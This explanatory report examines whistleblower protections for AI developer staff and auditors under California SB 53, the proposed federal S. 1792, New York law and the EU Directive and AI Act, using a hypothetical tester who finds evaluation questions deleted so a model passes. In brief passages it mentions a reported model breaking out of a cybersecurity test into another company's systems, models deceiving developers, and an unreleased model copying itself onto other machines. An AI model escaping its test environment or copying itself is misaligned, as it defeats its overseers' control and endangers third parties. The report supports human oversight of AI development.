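# Whistleblower protection for AI developers and auditors: the law, reporting to several regulators, and the evidence on what protection achieves

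## What whistleblower protection is and why AI companies raise the question

Whistleblower protection is the body of law that forbids employers from punishing people for reporting wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. Such punishment, called retaliation, may be dismissal, demotion, harassment, blacklisting, loss of pay or shares, or a lawsuit. The rules come from national and state statutes, European Union law and, in countries that ratify them, International Labour Organization treaties. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Legislators have since been considering whether the rules fit the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

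Scholars often start from Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's 1985 definition of whistleblowing, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act on them. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* also gives a narrower definition, which covers only the release of non-public information outside the normal channels as a moral protest. An employee who tells her manager is a whistleblower under the first definition but not the second. The wider definition fits practice better, since Beri and Baker (2026) found in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that half of the thirty whistleblowers they studied had first reported inside the organisation.

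Suppose a tester at a company that trains one of the world's largest AI models measures whether the model gives useful help to somebody who wants to make a biological weapon. The company has published a safety framework that commits it to hold back any model that does. The model passes, and the company releases it and reports the pass in its public safety summary. A week later, the tester reads the logs and sees that somebody deleted 40 of the 200 test questions the night before the final run. With those questions restored, the model fails. She does not know who deleted them or why.

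If she takes this to her manager or a regulator, she is blowing the whistle, but most people would call it leaking if she sent the logs to a reporter under a false name. The boundary is blurred, since a newspaper may be able to get something done and a leaker may act from conscience. Much of the legal difference depends on who receives the information. A protection law lists the people and bodies to whom a worker may report, and the press is often not on the list. Leaking also includes disclosures that expose no wrongdoing, such as a product's launch date.

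An employee who resigns and tells her colleagues that she has lost faith in the company is protesting, but she isn't whistleblowing unless she reveals hidden facts. *Whistleblowers and Organizational*, an article in the journal *Current Sociology*, makes this distinction and notes that either can happen inside an organisation or in public. One of its cases is Susan Ray, who reported a nurse's conduct towards psychiatric patients inside a Canadian hospital, without success, and then reported it to the profession's regulator, which angered her colleagues. Ray disclosed facts in both reports. A person can also protest and blow the whistle together, by resigning over a danger that she reports.

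The company itself must file incident reports. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), applies to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition covers certain harms that have already happened and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deleted test questions fit neither category, so the company would not have to file an incident report with the state about what the tester found. When a company does have to file one, the managers who do so may have something to hide.

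### Why states protect whistleblowers and why firms object

Protecting the tester mainly gives a state information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by the state's governor, notes that most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices is what developers choose or are required to disclose. It cites a 2024 index of 14 large developers, whose average score was 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures taken against them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes whistleblower laws as essentially a cheap way of gathering information, since the workers already have it. Protection also deters misconduct, because a manager tempted to delete test questions knows that any colleague who can read the logs might report it. It is also a matter of fairness, because the tester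 bears the consequences of a report that benefits everybody else. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers (the ranges allow for cases with missing facts). Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so these shares do not estimate the risk to an ordinary employee.

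Firms' first worry is confidentiality. LawAI concedes that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring one employee who had access to them. Firms also fear mistaken or exaggerated reports. In a letter quoted in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that researchers working on new things disagree about what is risky, and that the bill's danger test was "inherently subjective". They wanted protection to stay limited to reports of illegal acts. Firms also lose the chance to fix a problem quietly if they first hear of it from a regulator. If the tester had gone to the head of testing, her company might have restored the questions and withdrawn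 the model within a day. According to *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011), policy makers in some countries adopted this view in the 1990s and began to steer concerns inside organisations first, whereas American activists of the 1970s had wanted to break organisational secrecy. The objection would be stronger if workers usually went straight to the authorities. In Beri and Baker's sample of thirty, half did not go to the authorities at first, but more than 80% had gone outside their organisation by their last report, which suggests that internal reports often failed to resolve the problem. Some AI companies disagree with the trade associations, and Anthropic wrote to the legislature in support of SB 53.

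### Six questions for any protection law

Anyone drafting a whistleblower protection law has to decide whom it covers, what they may report, to whom, how well-founded their belief must be, who must prove what in court, and what remedies are available. SB 53 is a good statute to apply to the tester's case because its drafters addressed all six questions and had people in her position in mind.

Its protection extends to a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester qualifies, but a colleague in billing who came across the same logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report breaches of the law. The tester would not be covered either if she worked for a contractor or an outside auditing firm. Legislators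 removed contractors late in the bill's passage, and the Assembly committee noted that this left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) unprotected. LawAI had praised an earlier draft for including contractors, since outside testers are well placed to notice new risks. Bommasani and colleagues note that wider coverage may require developers to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements. A federal bill still before Congress would include independent contractors, as Legal 500 (2026) explains in *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*.

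SB 53 protects reports of two kinds of problem. One is a breach of the act's own transparency rules, which include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The other is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The tester's discovery qualifies both as a danger and as a probable false statement. If the deleted questions had concerned ordinary explosives,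 she would probably not be protected. LawAI reached that conclusion about an earlier draft of the bill, and the enacted wording seems to give the same result, because conventional explosives are not on the list and a false statement about them would not be about catastrophic risk.

The tester must also choose the right recipient. The section protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. The list of recipients does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though the act requires that office to accept incident reports from the public. A tester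 who reports to that office would do better to rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking to government agencies in general.

SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe", so the tester can be wrong and still be protected. The 40 questions may have been duplicates that an engineer removed for a good reason. Or the executives who approved the safety summary may not have known of the deletion, in which case the company may have a defence, since the ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. She is still protected if the logs gave her good grounds for her belief. The danger limb is harder to satisfy than the false-statement limb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the nature and timing of harm from powerful AI are hard to foresee and that experts disagree about them, so a "substantial and specific" danger may be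 hard to show. It discusses a proposal to require only a reasonable belief that the disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help the tester, but it is more subjective than the kind of standard the trade associations objected to as subjective.

Three months after her report, the company dismisses her in a round of redundancies. Whether she can prove retaliation depends heavily on who carries the burden of proof. Under SB 53, she has to show that her report was more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence") a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the only or main one. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If she carried the whole burden, she would have to reconstruct her managers' motives from documents they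 control.

The usual remedy in American law, LawAI explains, is compensation or the return of the job, which the worker seeks through a lawsuit or a complaint to a government agency. SB 53 adds lawyers' fees for a worker who wins and allows a court to grant a temporary order while the case is running. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant the order, and the order stays in force during an appeal. For the tester, an order in the first weeks might be worth more than damages years later. Some of the more than fifty federal laws with whistleblower provisions go beyond compensation and pay the whistleblower a reward, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Beri and Baker report that the two American financial market regulators pay 10–30% of the sanction that a tip produces. SB 53 offers no reward.

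### What is different about AI work

Much of what AI workers fear is not illegal. Before SB 53 the tester would have had a weak claim in California, because section 1102.5 requires a suspected breach of law, and a company that deletes its own test questions initially breaks only its own promise. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about a developer that releases a model without following its published safety policy. The people who signed the 2024 open letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks that worried them were not yet unlawful, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. SB 53 closes part of the gap by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so that an employee can report a broken promise as a violation. However, the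 company writes the framework, and vaguer promises leave employees with less to report.

Pay is the next difficulty, because AI companies often pay staff partly in equity that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years. A company can therefore retaliate against someone who has already left, and compensation based on lost wages may miss most of what she stands to lose. According to Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company; OpenAI backed down after press coverage. LawAI says such a contract can silence people even when a court would refuse to enforce it, since few will risk their savings on a judge's view of public policy. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, so the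 tester can go to the Attorney General whatever she has signed. It does not seem to release her from a promise not to criticise the company in public, because the act does not protect disclosures to the public.

Finally, her evidence is secret, and some of it should be. The 40 questions and the model's answers are commercially valuable and might also help somebody build a weapon. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer but, as LawAI stresses, only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This limit matters because many AI dangers are lawful. If the tester reports a false statement that SB 53 prohibits, she is fairly well protected. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 may protect her from dismissal, but she could still face a claim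 that she gave away trade secrets. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. Those rules protect the company's secrets once the state holds them, but they do little for an employee who cannot tell, before she sends the logs, whether she has found a violation.

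## What American law and pending bills offer AI workers

No general federal statute in the United States protects private-sector employees who report danger or wrongdoing at work. Congress has written protections into laws about particular industries, often after a disaster, and each law covers reports about its own subject. Sayidali and colleagues point to finance, where the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud and a few related offences. Dodd-Frank protects people who report breaches of securities law, but only if they have reported them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018).

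An AI worker can use these laws to report a safety concern only if it is also a financial one. For example, the tester in the previous section found that somebody had deleted 40 of the 200 weapons questions before her company's model passed. She might be reporting securities fraud if the company told investors about the pass, but if it told them nothing, she has no claim under either law, however dangerous the model is. The False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and may pay her a share of what the government recovers, has a similar limit. Legal 500 suggests that it could cover "AI washing", where a company overstates its use of AI. It might also cover a developer that used a false test result to sell a model to a federal agency.

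Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code gives employees of federal contractors something closer to the protection AI workers want. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" made to, among others, an inspector general or a member of Congress. It applies to developers that sell models to the government, although an employee might have to argue over whether it covers a danger unrelated to the government's contract. Senator Gary Peters has asked the Senate to take up S. 874, a bill that would expand the protections for contractors' staff, according to the Congressional Record. Government employees have had the same danger standard since the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened their protection. A federal scientist who tests a model is therefore protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law,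 while a company's own tester who reports the same results often is not.

State laws fill some of the gap. Most of them protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who name New York as the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which the legislature widened in 2021, protects current and former employees, as well as individual contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct either breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also covered good-faith reports of a similar kind of danger. The general statute in California, where many of the largest developers have their headquarters, still requires a suspected breach of law.

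Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask what would have happened if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body. The answer under existing law is unclear, because there may have been no violation to report before the model broke out.

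### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a US Senate bill, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against people for reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability".

Under the bill, an AI violation can be a breach of federal law that relates to AI or occurs during its development, deployment or use. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This second meaning is the main advance on most state laws, because the failure need not be illegal. If a worker reports a danger on the day she finds it, the company may reply that it had not yet failed to respond. A company that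 investigated for a week and decided the risk was acceptable did respond, so there will also be arguments over whether it did so "appropriately". The worker need not win these arguments to keep her protection, because the bill covers any conduct she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the standard as good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter, since an honest belief without reasonable grounds would not be enough.

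A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let somebody acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that her company has left its model weights on a poorly guarded server could report it without showing that the lapse breaks a law or endangers anybody. The definition applies only to systems comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so last year's weights may fall outside it even if a thief could still use them. The engineer would then have to present the lapse as a failure to respond to a danger to national security.

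The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, so it is much broader than California's SB 53, which applies only to companies that train very large models. A hospital technician who reports a dangerous diagnostic system could qualify, as could a contractor hired to test a chatbot. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation systems, which may cause trouble as companies build powerful models into ordinary software. The bill covered contractors when senators introduced it, although Sayidali and colleagues describe their inclusion as an improvement made by the later defence-bill version.

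Protection covers reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, and supervisors or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem, but does not list the press. It also covers people who testify or assist in an investigation.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury. A winning worker would get her job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay she is owed, with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. For example, a tester on $300,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work would be owed $450,000 in back pay, so she would receive $900,000 before interest. Her lost shares might not be doubled, because a court would have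 to decide whether unvested equity counts as back pay. If it does not, she would have to claim the shares as ordinary damages.

Finally, under the bill no contract could waive the rights it creates, and an employer could not make a worker go to arbitration before she seeks relief. The arbitration rule matters because many American employment contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator, whose proceedings are usually confidential. States cannot reliably forbid this, since the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state restrictions on such agreements. The waiver ban would stop a company from enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a worker for reporting to a regulator but, like SB 53's ban, it would not release her from a promise not to criticise the company in public. The bill also would not punish a company for drafting a threatening contract, so a departing employee who has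 never heard of S. 1792 might believe her contract and stay silent. The SEC's rules for the financial industry do punish such drafting, by forbidding companies to impede people from contacting the agency.

### How the burden of proof works

The bill refers to section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code for the burden of proof. Congress wrote that section in 2000 to protect airline workers who report safety problems, and has since used its procedure in other laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley.

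A case under the aviation procedure begins with a written complaint to the Department of Labor, which notifies the employer and lets it respond. The department dismisses the complaint without a full investigation unless the worker makes an initial showing that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. It also dismisses the complaint if the employer can already prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Otherwise, the department has 60 days to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint. It can then order the employer to reinstate the worker. Either side may object and ask for a hearing before a judge within the department, but an objection does not suspend the reinstatement order. The losing side can eventually appeal to a federal court of appeals.

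At the hearing, the worker and the company have the same burdens of proof as under SB 53. Suppose the company is laying off the 30 people with the lowest performance scores. After the tester's report, her manager cuts her teamwork score from 4 to 2, which puts her on the list. If she shows that the report influenced the new score, she has proved that it was a contributing factor, even though the company also had a genuine need to cut staff. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that she would have been on the list with a score of 4. If the records leave this in real doubt, she wins. Under the stricter "but-for" test used for many other employment claims, she would have had to prove that she would have kept her job if she had never made the report.

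The Supreme Court addressed the same test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case brought by an analyst whom the bank had dismissed after he complained of pressure to skew his research. The Court held unanimously that he did not have to prove that the bank intended to retaliate. The test still has a lower limit, however. In 2025 the appeals court, reconsidering the case, set aside the jury's verdict for Murray because the trial judge had told jurors that a report counted if it merely tended to affect the decision to dismiss him.

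The bill may also have adopted a short deadline by borrowing the aviation procedure. A worker can sue only after complaining to the Department of Labor. The aviation statute allows 90 days for that complaint, and S. 1792 sets no other deadline for it. The bill's six-year period, which Legal 500 contrasts with what it says is a three-year period under the Whistleblower Protection Act, applies only to the lawsuit. A worker who waited four months to see a lawyer could therefore lose her claim despite the six-year period. Congress extended the equivalent complaint deadline in Sarbanes-Oxley to 180 days and could do the same here with one sentence.

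### The bill's progress through Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 1792 in May 2025, and two other Republicans and three Democrats co-sponsored it. In a release from one of the Democrats, he argued that whistleblowers are among the best ways Congress has to keep up with the industry (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so its supporters had to persuade that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to him in favour of the bill.

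In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried another route, filing nearly identical provisions as amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as one it must pass. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own a week earlier, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. Democrats objected for reasons unrelated to the amendment: the bill's funding level and the president's military actions involving Iran. The Senate still had not passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text.

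Grassley also tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent in late September, Legal 500 reports, but the bill was still pending in November. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill quickly, and any one senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains. The article reports that one objection stopped a bill on data centres' energy costs that the House had passed by 417 votes to 3. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that in the same month Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would require developers to build in an emergency shutdown. The failure of Grassley's attempt is therefore weak evidence about how many senators oppose whistleblower protection.

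This left the final defence bill, which leaders of both chambers negotiate and can add to. On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that they had agreed to attach three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and expected to release the whole text within days. She did not mention whistleblower protection. Until the negotiators publish the text, it is unclear whether the amendment survived.

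If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Grassley and Coons could reintroduce the same text, but it would get a new number and go back to committee. Democrats will then control both chambers, after winning majorities in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The bill has equal numbers of sponsors from each party, so the change should not hurt it much, though it will need the support of new committee chairs who may have AI bills of their own.

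### The wider federal AI bills

Some of those AI bills would change what workers can report. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that includes whistleblower protections. Obernolte also sponsors Grassley's whistleblower proposal, S. 1792, which Sayidali and colleagues rate as the strongest federal proposal. They list its strengths as a reasonable-belief standard, protection for both internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration, and they credit the draft with the same strengths "to an extent."

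Lawmakers have since split the draft into several bills. Eleven bills carrying most of it passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules for the most powerful models went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would make developers publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside reviewers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Neither account of the bill mentions a whistleblower clause.

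The FRONTIER Act would help whistleblowers if Congress passed it together with S. 1792, because a developer that concealed an incident would then be breaking federal law, and reporting such a violation is plainly protected. Without S. 1792, the act might leave some whistleblowers worse off. The Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. California's law, SB 53, includes whistleblower rules. If Congress displaced the whole statute without adding a whistleblower clause, safety staff in California would lose their protection for reporting dangers. General laws such as New York's section 740 would probably survive, since they regulate employment and not the building of models. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*,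 report that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

### State laws on frontier AI

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its catastrophic-risk threshold as much narrower than the federal danger standard. Their criticism holds for reports of danger, but a report that a developer has broken the act's own rules, for instance by publishing no safety framework, does not have to meet the threshold.

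The act requires more of companies than S. 1792 does before any retaliation occurs. Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. Large ones must also share the reports that reach their anonymous channel, and the company's responses, with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses. The channel is open to any covered employee who believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause for their belief. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry can therefore use the channel, but she may not be protected if the company identifies her.

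The version of California's AI law that passed disappointed some of the people who had campaigned for it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The clearest example is the removal of contractors from coverage. The law also limits coverage to staff "responsible" for safety work, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to prove that safety was part of her job before a court will consider whether her employer punished her.

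Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has defended the law as commonsense guardrails that leave room for innovation. The governor had vetoed his more demanding bill a year earlier, which explains why he accepted limits, but it does not show that contractors are less likely than employees to find a danger or to suffer for reporting it. A better defence is that SB 53 adds to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which still covers every employee who reports a breach of law. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore still protected when reporting a false safety summary, because SB 53 makes such a false statement unlawful. This defence is much weaker for contractors, because section 1102.5 protects employees.

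New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, imposes similar transparency rules on large developers. An early version protected whistleblowers, but the legislature removed that part before passing the bill. The omission matters less to workers than it would in California, because section 740 already covers dangers as well as breaches of law, and the RAISE Act will create new duties whose breach workers can report. New York workers will still lack a right to an anonymous internal channel with regular updates. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, but workers there don't need it to be protected when they report a substantial and specific danger, because the state's general Whistleblower Act covers such reports.

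### The tester under three laws

The table shows how S. 1792, SB 53 and New York's section 740 would apply to the tester and to some variations on her case. Each person has a reasonable belief and, except in the last row, reports to a manager.

| Who reports, and what | S. 1792, if enacted | SB 53 | New York, section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester reports that the model helps with biological weapons | Protected | Protected | Protected |
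| A colleague in billing reports the same logs | Protected | Not protected, but section 1102.5 may apply | Protected |
| An individual contractor reports the same logs | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| The tester reports help with ordinary explosives | Protected | Probably not protected | Protected |
| An engineer reports that the newest model's weights are easy to steal | Protected | Only if the lapse breaches the act or creates a catastrophic danger | Only if the lapse breaks a law or endangers public health or safety |
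| The tester tells a journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

New York law also has a condition that the table omits: before going to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, so that it has a chance to correct the problem. The tester might be exempt, because one of the statute's exceptions covers a worker who reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. Somebody has already deleted 40 questions, which supports that belief. If a court disagreed, she might lose her protection for going to the state first. S. 1792 and SB 53 would let her choose where to go first.

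The laws also differ in how she could challenge her dismissal. Section 740 has no contributing-factor test, and it gives the company a defence if it dismissed her for reasons other than her report. She would probably have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report, which is hard when 29 other people lost their jobs on the same day. She could win reinstatement, back pay and, if the company acted maliciously, punitive damages, but her contract might force her to seek them in arbitration. SB 53 gives her the easier burden of proof and a chance of an early court order, though an arbitration clause could be an obstacle there too. S. 1792 would add double back pay and a route to a jury trial if she complained to the Department of Labor in time.

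None of the three settles what she may take as proof. S. 1792 protects a "lawful act", so the company could argue that copying the logs onto her own laptop was theft of trade secrets and that it dismissed her for the copying. She would be legally safer describing the logs to an investigator and telling him where to find them, but this works only if the logs are still there when he arrives.

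## What European law offers AI workers

The law on copying logs is clearer for an AI tester in Paris than for one in the United States. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects a worker from liability for obtaining the information she reports, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. It also protects her from liability for disclosing the information if she had reasonable grounds to believe that this was necessary to reveal a breach. Both protections cover trade secrets. The directive would therefore probably protect her if she copied logs that her job already lets her open, but not if she broke into a colleague's account.

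### How the Directive works

EU directives require governments to pass national laws that meet a set standard, so a worker usually sues under her own country's statute. A state may give her more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

The Directive covers reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, financial services, transport, nuclear safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and the security of computer networks. An act that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. Reports can also concern breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. The Directive does not override secrecy laws on classified information, which may matter to staff at developers that work for armed forces.

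The Directive protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, contractors' staff, job applicants and people who have left. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. According to the preamble, her motives do not matter. States must penalise anyone who knowingly reports something false.

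Every company with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel for reports. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the worker what it has done or plans to do. Member states must encourage workers to try this channel first where it is likely to work and they do not fear retaliation, but a worker may go straight to a public authority without giving a reason. (New York's section 740 generally expects workers to try their employer first.) The authority has the same deadlines, except that it may take six months to give feedback in justified cases.

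The conditions for going public are stricter. A worker who talks to the press keeps her protection if she first reported to an authority, whether or not she had also reported internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. A company's silence alone is not enough. She may go public without first reporting to an authority if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

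If the worker then loses her job, she has to prove only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Under the American contributing-factor test, the worker has to prove more at the start, but the company must then defend itself with clear and convincing evidence, which the Directive does not require.

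No contract, company policy or arbitration agreement can waive these rights. States must penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct reports or bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers. Workers can ask a court for temporary relief during a case and are entitled to full compensation at the end, but there is no reward for reporting.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

The Directive dates from 2019, and its list of areas does not mention AI. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the Directive to reports of infringements of that act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began on the same day. An employee's report about such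 a model can therefore now lead to a fine, and the Directive protects her for making it.

The duties of general-purpose model providers began in August 2025, but the July 2026 amendments postponed most requirements for "high-risk" systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for software that selects job applicants, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An engineer who finds today that her company's hiring software has none of the safeguards required from December 2027 has not found an infringement. As the deadline approaches, she could argue that one is very likely to occur, which is enough under the Directive.

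Before 2 August 2026, a worker had to fit her concern into one of the older areas. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI workers lists product safety, consumer protection, data protection and information security as the most likely. For example, an engineer could have reported that a chatbot leaked its users' medical details, because that would breach data protection law. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from a support organisation that Koch founded, argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act was itself a product safety law. This argument is doubtful, because the Directive protects product safety reports only where they concern the laws in its annex. The Commission also disagreed, warning in a statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* that workers who broke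 non-disclosure agreements to report breaches of the AI Act had no legal protection against retaliation.

Article 87 does not help a worker whose concern does not involve a breach of EU rules. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its safety duties for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Engineers might find an unreleased model copying itself onto other machines, and their company might keep using it to write code for its own staff. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal use qualify as systemic. The engineers could point to the European Commission's *Safety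 & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for such models, whose signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is voluntary, and breaking it is not necessarily an infringement of the act.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. It accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the office confirms receipt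 within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The anonymity matters because the Directive lets each state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. But if only four people could open the logs that the tester sends, her company may still work out who sent them once the office asks about them. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, three designated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on her identity. The Initiative considers the rules promising but cannot verify how they work in practice. It also has some stake in them because it gave limited input on the channel's policies.

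Protection from retaliation comes from the Directive, not from the AI Office's reporting tool. The Directive treats a report to an EU body in the same way as a report to a national authority. A worker dismissed after reporting to the AI Office must go to a national court, because the office cannot give her back her job. Staff outside the EU can also use the tool, but the Directive protects only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. A safety researcher in San Francisco who reports to the office would therefore have only confidentiality to rely on, unless an American law covers her report.

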